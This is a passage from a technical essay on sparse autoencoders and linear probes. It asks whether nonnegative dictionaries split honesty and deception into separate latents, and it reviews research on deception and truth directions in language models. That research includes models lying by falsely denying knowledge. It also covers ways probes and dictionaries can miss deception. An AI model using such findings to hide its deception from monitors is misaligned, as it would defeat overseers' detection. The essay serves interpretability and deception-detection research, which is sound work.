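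If directions can have negative entries, they can cancel each other even when every weight is positive. In the example with eyes and mouths, take the directions (1, 1, −½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1, 1), which have a cosine of −0.8. The eyes-only image is 4/3 of the first plus 2/3 of the second, so the mouth pixels are −2/3 + 2/3 = 0. NMF prevents this kind of cancellation. Donoho and Stodden point out more generally that nonnegative weights alone always leave infinitely many factorizations, because any cone that contains the data lies inside a wider one.

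Sparsity removes some of this freedom. Across the three images, "eyes" and "mouth" need four nonzero weights in total, while the two cancelling directions need six. A signed dictionary with the components "eyes" and "whole face" also needs four, because the mouth can be written as the whole face minus the eyes. Nonnegative weights exclude this dictionary but not the cancelling pair, which sparsity excludes. Together, the two constraints leave only "eyes" and "mouth" among the exact dictionaries with two components. This result depends on the width of the dictionary, since adding a third component for the whole face would reduce the count to three.

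Experiments on autoencoders suggest that the face result came largely from the constraint on directions. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2015) started with an older kind of sparse autoencoder, whose hidden values always lie between 0 and 1. Its codes were therefore already nonnegative, but on the ORL faces its features were blends of whole faces. When the researchers penalized negative weights in the encoder and decoder, most features showed recognizable eyes, noses or mouths.

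The error on test faces also fell, from 8.64 to 5.49. Some of that improvement may have come from dropping the old penalty, which had shrunk all weights, including positive ones. Like Hoyer, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found that NMF, with its strict constraints, learned mostly holistic features from the same faces.

The same penalty would make little sense for language models, because their activations have entries of both signs and directions without negative entries could not reconstruct them. The biological argument also applies poorly, since a model's internal values, unlike firing rates, can be negative.

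A narrower argument for nonnegativity still holds and is useful. An active nonnegative latent always pushes the reconstruction the same way, so a label based on its strongest examples at least refers to the right end of its direction. A signed latent can push either way, so it needs two labels. Nonnegativity also prevents a dictionary from using a negative weight to describe one thing as another with something subtracted. These properties make the dictionary easier to interpret whether or not activations resemble photographs, but they don't guarantee that the latents are the model's own parts.

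### Semi-NMF on language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to a language model's MLP layers. An MLP layer computes a vector of neuron values from each activation, then adds a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron and each weighted by that neuron's value, to the residual stream. Shafran et al. cite Lee and Seung's parts argument to justify keeping the coefficients nonnegative, but they allow directions to have negative entries because neuron values often have both signs.

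Their dataset was small by the standards of SAE training. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each of 20 concepts, then collected the neuron values for every token in the 200 sentences. The algorithm alternates between finding the best directions for the current coefficients by least squares and updating the coefficients with a multiplicative rule that keeps them nonnegative. In each direction it keeps only the largest 1% of entries by absolute value (5% for GPT-2), so that every feature is a small group of neurons. They extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small.

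Shafran and colleagues first tested whether each feature detects the concept its strongest examples suggest. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's average similarity to the first group and its average similarity to the second, so zero means no difference. More than 75% of the features scored above zero across the layers and models. In Llama, the average ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. The features performed about as well as latents from large public SAEs, and better than SAEs with the same number of latents that the team trained on the same sentences.

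In the second test, they added each feature to the model while it continued the words "I think that". They generated eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and they kept the best result for each feature. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every tested layer and often matched or beat the difference in means. Its absolute scores were modest, with the highest average combined score for Llama being 0.45 out of 2, at layer 23.

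This is good evidence that nonnegative coefficients are compatible with useful features, but not much evidence about whether the constraint helps. The SAEs in the comparison also had nonnegative latents, so the constraint can't explain why semi-NMF did better. The small SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because Shafran and colleagues found it hard to train them on so little data without getting either dense or dead latents. They left out PCA, a signed alternative, because SAEs had beaten it in earlier work. They also brought subtraction back when steering by trying both signs for each feature, reasoning that some features may suppress a concept instead of promoting it.

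Their analysis of weekdays also shows subtraction inside the directions. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons that all seven weekday features share raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belong only to the Tuesday feature raised "Tuesday" by 0.5 and lowered the other six days by between 2.2 and 3.3. If the two effects added up, "Tuesday" would gain 6.2 and "Monday" only 2.5. The model seems to produce "Tuesday" partly by raising the scores of all the day names and partly by lowering those of the other six, even though every coefficient in the factorization is nonnegative.

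Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison with signed components in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*. They collected residual-stream activations from an image-captioning model as it produced a given word, such as "dog", and decomposed them into 20 concepts with PCA, k-means clustering or semi-NMF. K-means is the strictest of the three because it assigns each activation to a single cluster, while semi-NMF lets an activation belong to several clusters to different degrees.

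The semi-NMF concepts for "dog" included hot dogs, black fur, long hair, puppies, and dogs playing or running. To label a concept, Parekh and colleagues listed the words that its direction made most likely. They measured how well the words for an image's strongest concept matched the image. For "dog", semi-NMF scored 0.610, compared with 0.519 for random words and 0.783 for human captions. Semi-NMF and k-means both clearly outperformed PCA on this measure, but different k-means concepts shared 50% of their words on average, compared with 9% for semi-NMF and 0.4% for PCA. Parekh and colleagues concluded that semi-NMF offered the best balance between the two measures.

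PCA differs from semi-NMF in more than its signs, since its directions must be at right angles and its coefficients aren't sparse. The scoring also puts PCA at a disadvantage, because it picks an image's strongest concept by the magnitude of the coefficient but takes the words only from the positive end of the direction. An image with a coefficient of −5 would thus be compared with words for the wrong end. This weakens the result as evidence about what the model represents, but it also illustrates the practical argument for nonnegativity, which is that standard labelling methods treat each direction as having one meaning.

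### Absence without an opposite

The remaining defence is that many concepts can be absent but have no opposite. A passage may mention the Golden Gate Bridge often, once or not at all, but it can't mention the bridge fewer than zero times. If a signed latent for the bridge took the value −3 on some text, the negative value would have to mean something else, such as the presence of an unrelated concept that shares the latent.

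The same is true of most concepts found in feature dictionaries, such as names, places, programming languages and topics. Zero is a natural minimum for these concepts, as it is for a word count. A signed dictionary can represent them by never using the negative side of the latent, but nothing in its training objective keeps that side empty. If it is useful to represent a second concept there, the latent may acquire two unrelated meanings. In Wieciech and colleagues' audit, a judge rarely found a nameable opposition between the two sides of a signed latent, which suggests that this is a real risk.

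The argument is weaker for concepts that do have opposites, because absence then becomes a third possibility. Film reviews are a convenient example. A review may praise, criticize, do both or do neither, as when it only lists the cast. Suppose that praise and criticism each have a strength of 3 when present:

| Review | Two nonnegative latents (praise, criticism) | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|
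| Praise only | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Criticism only | (0, 3) | −3 |
| Both | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

Two nonnegative latents distinguish all four cases, while the signed latent gives the same value to a mixed review and a cast list. This works only if the model represents praise and criticism in directions that aren't exact opposites. Otherwise, the two contributions cancel in the activation, and no dictionary can tell the two texts apart.

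A single nonnegative latent represents a concept with an opposite less well than two nonnegative latents or one signed latent. A latent for praise is zero on both a hostile review and a cast list, so it doesn't distinguish the opposite of praise from its absence. Negative values are meaningless for the bridge latent because a bridge has no opposite, but by the same reasoning, a concept that does have one needs a second latent or a sign. A dictionary with only an honesty latent would not distinguish a lie from a soup recipe, which is neither deceptive nor notably candid, or record that an honest confession describes a deception.

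## When training gives an axis one latent, two or none

Training, not the definition of an SAE, determines how many latents an axis gets, because it favours whichever directions, latent values and offset give the lowest loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out what the lowest loss requires and gives an exact solution for data on a single line. That solution depends on how common each position on the line is, and in some cases the nonnegativity rule doesn't change it.

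### The loss on a single line

The objective that Dorrell studies is to minimize the average over all tokens of

‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + 2λ × (sum of the values in z)

with z ≥ 0 and every column of D of length 1. Without the fixed length, training could halve the sparsity penalty by halving every latent value and doubling every direction. Dorrell calls the condition z ≥ 0 "common but non-essential". The analysis leaves out the encoder and assumes the best possible z for each token, so it describes an idealized SAE. On a single line, however, a ReLU encoder can compute the best z, so the result also holds for an ordinary ReLU SAE.

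If a token lies at distance r from the offset and a latent pointing towards it has value a, the token adds (r − a)² + 2λa to the loss. When r is at least λ, this is smallest at a = r − λ, where it equals 2λr − λ², so the loss grows linearly with distance. When r is less than λ, the best value of a is zero, so the token activates no latent and adds r² to the loss.

For small λ, the best offset is the median of the tokens along the line, because that point has the smallest total distance to them. If more than half of the tokens are at one end of the line, the median is at that end, and a single latent can represent all the others. If neither end has half of the tokens, there are tokens on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs an antipodal pair.

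A third latent cannot lower the loss, because it would have to point the same way as one of the first two. The proof rules out a separate latent even for a small cluster of extreme values, a possibility Dorrell had wondered about. In a simulation with ten latents available, only two became active, and their values matched the formula.

### Two mixtures of honest and deceptive text

As an invented example, suppose that honest text sits at −1 on an axis, deceptive text sits at +1, and λ = 0.1, so that the loss is the squared error plus 0.2 times the latent values.

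In case A, 98% of tokens are honest and 2% are deceptive. If the offset is at −1, with a single latent for deception, honest tokens have zero loss. A deceptive token is 2 away from the offset, so its latent takes the value 1.9 and its loss is 0.1² + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.39. The average loss over all tokens is 0.02 × 0.39, or about 0.008. If the offset is instead at 0, with one latent for each pole, every token is 1 away and has a loss of 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19, about 24 times the average loss with the single latent.

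Case B adds ordinary text at 0, and the tokens are 20% honest, 60% ordinary and 20% deceptive. With a pair of latents and the offset at 0, the loss is zero on ordinary text and 0.19 on each of the other 40% of tokens, for an average of 0.076. The best single nonnegative latent has an average loss of 0.16. Its offset is −0.6, so it reconstructs honest text 0.4 away from its true position and gives ordinary text a latent value of 0.5.

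| Dictionary | Loss in case A | Loss in case B |
|---|---|---|
| One nonnegative latent, best offset | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| Two opposed nonnegative latents, offset at 0 | 0.19 | 0.076 |
| One signed latent, best offset | 0.008 | 0.076 |

In case A, dropping the nonnegativity rule changes nothing. A signed latent could take the value −0.9 on honest text, but it would then incur a penalty on 98% of tokens. The best solution keeps the offset at −1 and the latent at zero on honest text, just as it does with the rule in place. Honesty has no latent with or without the rule because the offset already represents it.

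In case B, the rule's only effect is to split the axis between two latents, which together reach the same loss as one signed latent.

Dorrell's formula gives the threshold between the two cases. If a share q of the tokens are at one end, the best single latent pointing away from that end leaves those tokens with an error of λ(1 − q)/q. A second latent lowers the loss only if this error exceeds λ, which happens when q is below one half. The error is 0.4 in case B, where q = 0.2, which is four times λ, and 0.002 in case A.

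So an axis with only two positions never needs a pair of latents, since one of the positions always holds at least half of the tokens. Even on an evenly balanced set of honest and deceptive text, one latent and two latents tie at 0.19. A pair becomes worthwhile when much of the text lies between the two positions. The axis for honesty and deception resembles case A if the model represents recipes, weather reports and computer code in the same place as honest statements, and case B if it represents them as neither honest nor deceptive.

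The JumpReLU and TopK designs limit the number of active latents rather than the sum of their values, so the best offset is close to the most common position instead of the median. In both examples the most common position is also the median, so the preferred dictionaries stay the same. TopK favors the pair less strongly in case B, because it doesn't penalize active latents until a token's k places are full. One latent with the offset at −1 would reconstruct all three positions exactly, but it would take up a place on 80% of tokens, compared with 40% for the pair.

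### How a pole becomes the default

The case A dictionary represents deception with a latent and the honest position in its offset, which no one labels. Someone who ranks the latents by how differently they respond to honest and deceptive prompts will therefore find one for deception and none for honesty, and might wrongly conclude that the model represents only deception.

The honesty latent is missing because honesty is so common in the training data. If 98% of the tokens were deceptive, the best offset would be at +1, the single latent would point towards honesty, and deception would be the default. The model's axis would be the same in both cases.

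In case A, a zero on the deception latent means the text is honest, but in case B the text could be either honest or ordinary. The deception latents in the two cases would have nearly identical top examples and probably identical labels, so a researcher could not tell from the label which case applies.

To check whether honesty is the default, a researcher can take a probe direction r, the difference between the mean activations on honest and deceptive text, and project both means and the offset b onto it. If the projection of b is close to that of the honest mean, honesty is probably the default. The check is more reliable if it replaces b with the average reconstruction when the deception latent is set to zero, because other latents that are active on most text can also move the reconstruction along r.

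### Rare poles and full dictionaries

An axis gets no latents if every token on it lies within λ of the offset, because no latent, signed or nonnegative, would then lower the loss. With λ = 0.1, an axis whose poles were at −0.05 and +0.05 would stay in the reconstruction error.

More often, perhaps, the dictionary simply has no room. A latent that covers one pole lowers the loss by about

(share of tokens at that pole) × (distance from the offset − λ)²

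Suppose that 98% of tokens are ordinary text at 0, 1.9% are honest at −1 and 0.1% are deceptive at +1. An honesty latent lowers the loss by 0.015, and a deception latent lowers it by 0.0008. If a latent for some unrelated topic would lower it by 0.005 and the dictionary has room for only two more latents, they go to honesty and the unrelated topic. The honesty latent is zero on both ordinary and deceptive text, so the dictionary reconstructs deceptive text at 0 instead of +1.

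The nonnegativity rule does real harm here. A signed latent for honesty could take negative values on deceptive text, so the dictionary would not need a second latent for deception. A signed latent helps most when the dictionary is narrow and one pole is much rarer than its opposite. In a dictionary with tens of millions of latents, a saving of 0.0008 may well be enough for the rare pole to get its own latent.

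### One axis among thousands

Real activations vary along thousands of directions at once, and they all share one offset. Dorrell finds that for small λ, in a dictionary wide enough to reach the lowest possible loss, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Tokens that lie in the same direction from that point can share a latent. When Dorrell trained 30 latents on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, only four became active, one for each arm, whereas a signed dictionary would need two.

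The geometric median depends on every kind of variation in the data, so it may not fall at the median of the honesty axis. Training also tends to divide honesty by topic, much as the sparsity penalty in Hoyer's experiment gave double bars their own components. Suppose that "honest" and "medical" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and a token contains both. Describing the token takes either two general latents with values totaling about 2 or one latent that points straight at the token with a value of about 1.41. Given enough latents, training therefore favors a separate latent for honest medical text, and neither general latent is active on that text.

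Dorrell proves a related result about nested concepts. If a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is, the loss can be lowered further, so an optimal dictionary will not contain that pair. One common outcome is absorption, where the "dog" latent is no longer active on labradors and only the "labrador" latent represents them. Likewise, a general deception latent could be zero on a dishonest sales pitch because a latent specific to dishonest sales pitches is active instead. This gap does not come from the nonnegativity constraint, and allowing signed latents would not obviously remove it.

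The theory also limits how often opposed latents can be active. Dorrell shows that if two concepts never occur together and some tokens activate neither of their latents, each latent can be active on at most 1/(1 − c) of the tokens, where c is the cosine between the two latents.

| Cosine between the two latents | Most tokens either latent can be active on |
|---|---|
| −1 (exact opposites) | 50% |
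| −0.5 | 67% |
| 0 (unrelated) | No limit |

Past the limit, training can lower the loss by changing the latents, for instance by moving the offset to the more common pole. An honesty latent active on 60% of tokens could therefore remain alongside a deception latent if the cosine between them is −0.5, but not if it is −1.

SAEs trained with an ordinary encoder may not reach these optima, so Dorrell tested a GPT-2 Small SAE with 24,576 latents. On web text like the SAE's training data, none of 14 million pairs of frequently active latents broke the conditions. The theory also predicts that an active latent's contribution falls short by λ along its direction. The median λ for this SAE was 2.32, and the median measured shortfall was 2.38.

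The same SAE did violate the conditions on code and on French and German Wikipedia. One latent that responds to foreign words in English text was active on so much of the French text that some grammar latents were never active without it. The SAE's training data thus determines what counts as the default. If researchers train an SAE on web pages and then use it on transcripts of a model that lies often, its offset still reflects the share of deception in the web pages.

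### Antipodal pairs in trained SAEs

Good evidence supports the prediction that frequent variation toward both ends of an axis produces a pair of latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Researchers had suspected that such latents were faults of training, and some had added penalties to remove them.

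To find pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score. They compared it with every other latent j and took the largest value of

cos(encoder row i, encoder row j) × cos(decoder direction i, decoder direction j)

For an antipodal pair, both cosines are close to −1, so their product is close to 1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues looked for them and found none. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Denser latents tended to score higher in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, on GPT-2 Small and on Google's Gemma 2 2B. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token, as one would expect if they were the positive and negative halves of one number.

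Finding pairs doesn't show whether the model or the training procedure produces them. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation, and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The dense variation is therefore a property of the model's activations.

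The split into halves comes from the rule that activations can't be negative. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues found that the pairs disappear when the SAE uses AbsTopK, which allows negative activations. Together, the two results are the best direct evidence for Zhu and colleagues' claim that nonnegative SAEs split two-ended directions.

One of the pairs, latents 13748 and 14325 in layer 25, is an example of a split quantity. Their combined value correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain its next-token prediction is. When Sun and colleagues removed the variation along this direction, the entropy changed far more than it did for random latents. The change was smaller when they froze the model's normalization step, which suggests that the model regulates its confidence through that step. Uncertainty can be above or below a typical level,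 and the SAE uses two latents to represent it.

The other dense latents that Sun and colleagues could classify track things like the position in a sentence or paragraph, the first letter of the next word, and whether the current word carries meaning or only grammar. None of their categories resembles honesty, and they explained fewer than half of the dense latents. The individual pairs may not be the model's own axes. The workshop paper reports that SAEs trained from different starting points learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues also accept that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's directions.

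A sparse dictionary may be poorly suited to this part of the activation, whether or not its latents can be negative. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes adding a small linear channel to SAEs. The channel passes on 24 dimensions of the activation without any sparsity, and its coordinates can be positive or negative. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the channel cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%, and probes that could use only a few latents became more accurate.

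Deception is probably rare in SAE training text, so the less active latents are more relevant to it. These latents usually have lower antipodality scores. The theory predicts low scores for concepts without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, because most tokens sit at the minimum and one latent is enough. But scores would also be low if opposites existed and were the default, were too rare for training to produce a latent for them, or lay in a direction that was far from exactly opposite. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, so the scarcity of pairs among rare latents is only weak evidence that rare concepts have no opposites.

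### Opposite directions with unrelated meanings

Some pairs have no fixed meaning at either end. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents 7541 and 2009 have nearly opposite directions. In one text, the first was active on facts about a casino and the second on passages about the search for a buyer. In another text, they were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model uses such an axis as a register to record which of the current text's main topics is under discussion.

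They tested this by steering. They gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages on which each latent of a pair was active. The model then continued the text three times, once without steering and once steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the activation's existing component along the pair and added a vector twice as large as the latent's earlier activity in that text. Another language model judged which set of passages each continuation resembled, or called it unclear.

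Sun and colleagues counted the cases in which steering changed the judgement. If steering had no effect, about half of these changes should go in the intended direction. The figure was 81.5% for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for another in layer 12. They then repeated the judgement with passages taken from other texts. For the 11 pairs they report, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. So the steered continuations resembled what the latents had tracked in the original text, but usually not what they had tracked in other texts.

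Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract meaning that neither the researchers nor the judge recognized could produce the same pattern. Either way, healthcare and press conferences are not opposites. An antipodal pair shows that activations vary in both directions along a line, but we need separate evidence for what each end means. If a deception latent had an almost exact opposite, the opposite latent might represent honesty, or it might represent whatever else the text tends to discuss when no one is lying.

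A signed latent would have the same problem. It would represent both the casino and the buyer with one number, but that number would represent something else in the next text. This could be one reason the judge in Wieciech and colleagues' audit of signed latents so rarely identified an opposition.

### What each encoder can single out

The offset and the frequency of each pole determine what a dictionary ideally contains, but the encoder also limits what it can contain. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the nonlinearity in an SAE as a projection onto a set of permitted codes, such as those without negative entries. This set determines the shape of the region where a latent can be active, and a latent can represent a concept cleanly only if the concept's activations fit a region of that shape.

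ReLU and JumpReLU latents have flat boundaries, so a deception latent needs deceptive text on one side and all other text, both honest and ordinary, on the other. On a single axis, the active side always includes one end, so no latent can be active only in the middle. In case B, ordinary text can't have its own latent, and a reader of the dictionary can recognize it only by both pole latents being zero.

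TopK latents compete with each other, so whether one is active depends on the rest of the activation. Hindupur and colleagues show that this suits concepts that differ in angle, and that fixing k amounts to assuming every concept needs the same number of dimensions. Competition can also make a latent zero even though the model represents its concept. In a mildly deceptive passage about chemistry, for example, the deception latent may be zero because k latents for chemistry and style all have higher pre-activations.

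Hindupur and colleagues conclude that changing an SAE's architecture can reveal some concepts and hide others, so SAEs are not interchangeable. They support this with experiments on concepts that no flat boundary can separate and on concepts with different numbers of dimensions. They don't test the sign rule, which they assume in their framework.

A dictionary can also avoid the choice between signed and nonnegative amounts of a direction by using points in activation space as its entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts standard SAEs with methods of this kind, which reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of a few points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In case A, one entry could be at −1 and another at +1. Honest text would then have a weight of one on the honest entry, so honesty would appear in the dictionary even though it describes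 98% of the data.

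## Whether honesty and deception lie on one axis inside models

A nonnegative dictionary can wrongly split honesty and deception into separate features only if the model represents them on one axis. Researchers usually infer such an axis by comparing honest text with deceptive text, but comparing two groups produces a single axis however the model represents them.

### Why two groups always give one line

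A difference in means exists whether or not the two groups are opposites, as with cats and tax law. A two-class probe has the same limitation. It learns one weight vector, so anything that raises the score for honesty lowers the score for deception by the same amount. If a model had unrelated features for honesty and deception, the probe could give the first a positive weight and the second a negative one, and might classify perfectly. Its accuracy would show that the two groups differ, but not that they are opposites.

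A third group of text, expressing neither honesty nor deception, helps test whether the two lie on one axis. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from film reviews. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" contrasts two opposite judgements, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" contrasts a judgement with the absence of one. The two comparisons generally give different vectors.

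### A test with a neutral baseline

Let h, d and n be the average activations on honest, deceptive and neutral text. The test compares the two departures from neutral:

u = h − n

v = d − n

cosine = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine near −1 between u and v means that honest and deceptive text differ from neutral text in opposite directions, as they would on one axis. A cosine near 0 suggests two separate features. The ordinary difference in means, u − v, can't distinguish these cases because n cancels out.

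Suppose that h = (3, 2) and d = (1, 2). The difference in means is always (2, 0), but the result of the test depends on where neutral text lies:

| Neutral mean n | u | v | Cosine | Simplest interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | One axis, with neutral text in the middle |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | Two separate features |
| (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | Undefined | One axis, with neutral text at the honest pole |
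| (4, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | 1 | One axis, with neutral text beyond the honest pole |

With n at (3, 2), honesty is the default, as in case A, where the SAE's offset represents honesty and only deception gets a latent. Real averages never coincide exactly, so a researcher could still compute a cosine, but it would mostly reflect noise and small differences in wording. The lengths of u and v therefore matter as much as the angle. An error in n also biases the test, because it enters u and v with the same sign and pushes the cosine upwards. Estimating n from separate neutral texts for u and v is safer.

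A cosine near 0 is harder to interpret than one near −1. With n at (2, 1), the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) could be two unrelated features. They could also be a signed honesty axis along the first coordinate plus a shared feature, (0, 1), that is active whenever truthfulness is at issue. In general, if u = s + a and v = s − a, where the shared part s is at right angles to the signed part a, the cosine is

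(‖s‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²)

If the vectors for honesty and deception have a shared component and a perpendicular component with opposite signs, their cosine similarity is −0.6 when the shared component is half as long as the opposed one. It is 0 when the two components are equally long, so a shared component can hide a real axis.

Text that is both honest and deceptive could help distinguish the two interpretations. If honesty and deception are separate features that add, such text should lie at n + u + v = (2, 3). If they are ends of one axis and cancel, it should lie at n + s = (2, 2). Good examples are hard to find, though. For example, an honest confession describes a deception, but it may activate only the model's feature for the topic of deception, not the one for deceiving someone.

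### What counts as neutral

A soup recipe used as the neutral text would differ from both honest and deceptive answers in topic and style. Those differences would enter both u and v and push their cosine towards 1. Matching the topics reduces this problem. For one of their datasets, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote two opposing and two neutral sentences on each sentiment or policy topic.

An answer to the same question, without any instruction about honesty, is a closer match. But developers train chat models to be honest, so this answer may already sit at the honest pole. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default assistant persona to a direction in activation space, and reports that both deliberate prompts and some natural conversations can move the model away from the assistant end. The default persona therefore has its own position, and leaving honesty out of the prompt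 does not remove that persona.

Other candidates for the neutral baseline are refusals, statements with no known truth value and sentences the model has no reason to believe or disbelieve. These are neutral in different senses, so it helps to run the test with several of them. If the cosine changes from −0.9 to 0 when the baseline changes, the result depends as much on the choice of baseline as on how the model represents honesty.

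### Truth, honesty, deception, role-play and refusal

Honesty and deception need to be defined as carefully as the baseline. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's beliefs, which excludes mistakes. The paper infers those beliefs from the answers the model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to lie.

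Suppose that a user asks for the capital of Australia:

| Reply | True? | Matches the model's belief? | Intent to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney", from a model that has learned the wrong answer | No | Yes | No |
| "Sydney", from a model that knows better and wants to mislead | No | No | Yes |
| "Sydney", spoken by a character in a story the user requested | No | No | No |
| "I don't know", from a model that knows and hides it | No | No | Yes |
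| "I won't answer that" | Neither | Not applicable | No |
| "Most people think of Sydney first", to suggest that it is the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, separates fabrication, omission and the misleading use of true facts. It also distinguishes misleading output in general from strategic deception, which requires a goal.

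In much of the data for deception probes, the deceptive answer is false, the model doesn't believe it, and the prompt asks for a lie. A direction can therefore separate deceptive answers from honest ones by tracking any of these three properties.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, separated two of them. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so that true statements went against the user's expectations, and they labelled the true statements as lies. A probe trained on this data scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.28 means the probe tends to rank them backwards. The probe had probably learned something about literal truth, which the new labels reversed.

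Al Zami and colleagues computed separate directions for role-play and knowledge. For the role-play direction, they had a model play deceptive and honest roles, then subtracted the average activation for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones. For the knowledge direction, they inserted the same denials of knowledge as replies to 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, so the wording of the replies was the same for both sets. They then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

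They then tested the persona and knowledge directions on replies that all read "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The main persona directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, only reached the edge of the random range on Gemma, and clearly exceeded it in one case on Mistral. The persona directions responded mostly to how a reply was worded. The knowledge direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Playing a deceptive character and denying something the model knows therefore correspond to at least partly different directions, although both could be called "deception".

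Refusal may be represented differently still. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, cites work by Galeone and colleagues, who found that the direction for whether a model recognizes a subject is orthogonal to the direction for refusing questions about it.

### From truth directions to honesty vectors

Most early work on this geometry concerned the truth of statements, not the honesty of the model. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark separated true statements from false ones using the difference between their mean activations. Their datasets included simple templates such as "The city of … is in …". Later researchers found that a direction learned from affirmative statements often failed to separate true negated statements from false ones.

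Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a solution in *Truth is Universal* (2024), which uses two directions. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write their model essentially as

x ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated.

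For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(g + q), and for negated ones it is 2(g − q). If g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2), these differences point along (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of −0.6. A probe that learned only the affirmative difference would score false negated statements above true ones, while a probe along the general direction g would work on both kinds. A probe's failure to transfer from affirmative to negated statements therefore doesn't show that a general direction is missing.

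The equation puts true and false statements at equal distances on either side of μ, but with only two classes this is an assumption. The same limitation applies to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), which covers 14 models and uses an axis built from the differences between paired true and false statements.

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues studied the model's own honesty using pairs in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, credit them with showing that directions derived from such pairs can influence a model's honesty as well as detect it. Because the statement is the same in both cases, its truth can't explain a difference between them, but the instruction can. A vector from these pairs may therefore partly represent "the prompt asked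 for deception".

Even truth directions vary with the layer, task and prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that they emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks. Simple instructions to judge correctness also changed their geometry. A cosine similarity measured at one layer with one prompt format may therefore not hold for other layers or formats.

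### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and a third class, statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained one probe to separate true statements from the rest and another to separate false statements from the rest. If the three classes lay on one line with the invented statements in the middle, the two probe directions would be exact opposites.

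Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions did not lie on one line. They measured the effective rank of each pair of directions, which is 1 if the two lie on one line and 2 if they are at right angles. It averaged 1.73 for a standard classifier that read the last token and 1.93 for their own method, which reads every token and transferred better between datasets. Assuming the usual definition of effective rank and vectors of equal length, these values correspond to cosines of roughly −0.8 and −0.5. Three unrelated groups at equal distances from one another would also give −0.5 if a researcher compared each group's average with the average of the rest.

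The invented names complicate this result because true and false statements both mention real things, so detecting familiar names can help both probes. This shared component makes their directions less opposed. The paper's own method must also reject words that come before a claim is complete, such as "The city of", so both of its directions may also include a component that marks the end of a claim. The result is good evidence that the three classes don't lie on one line, but it doesn't rule out a signed truth axis with other features added to it.

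### Whether one direction covers several kinds of lie

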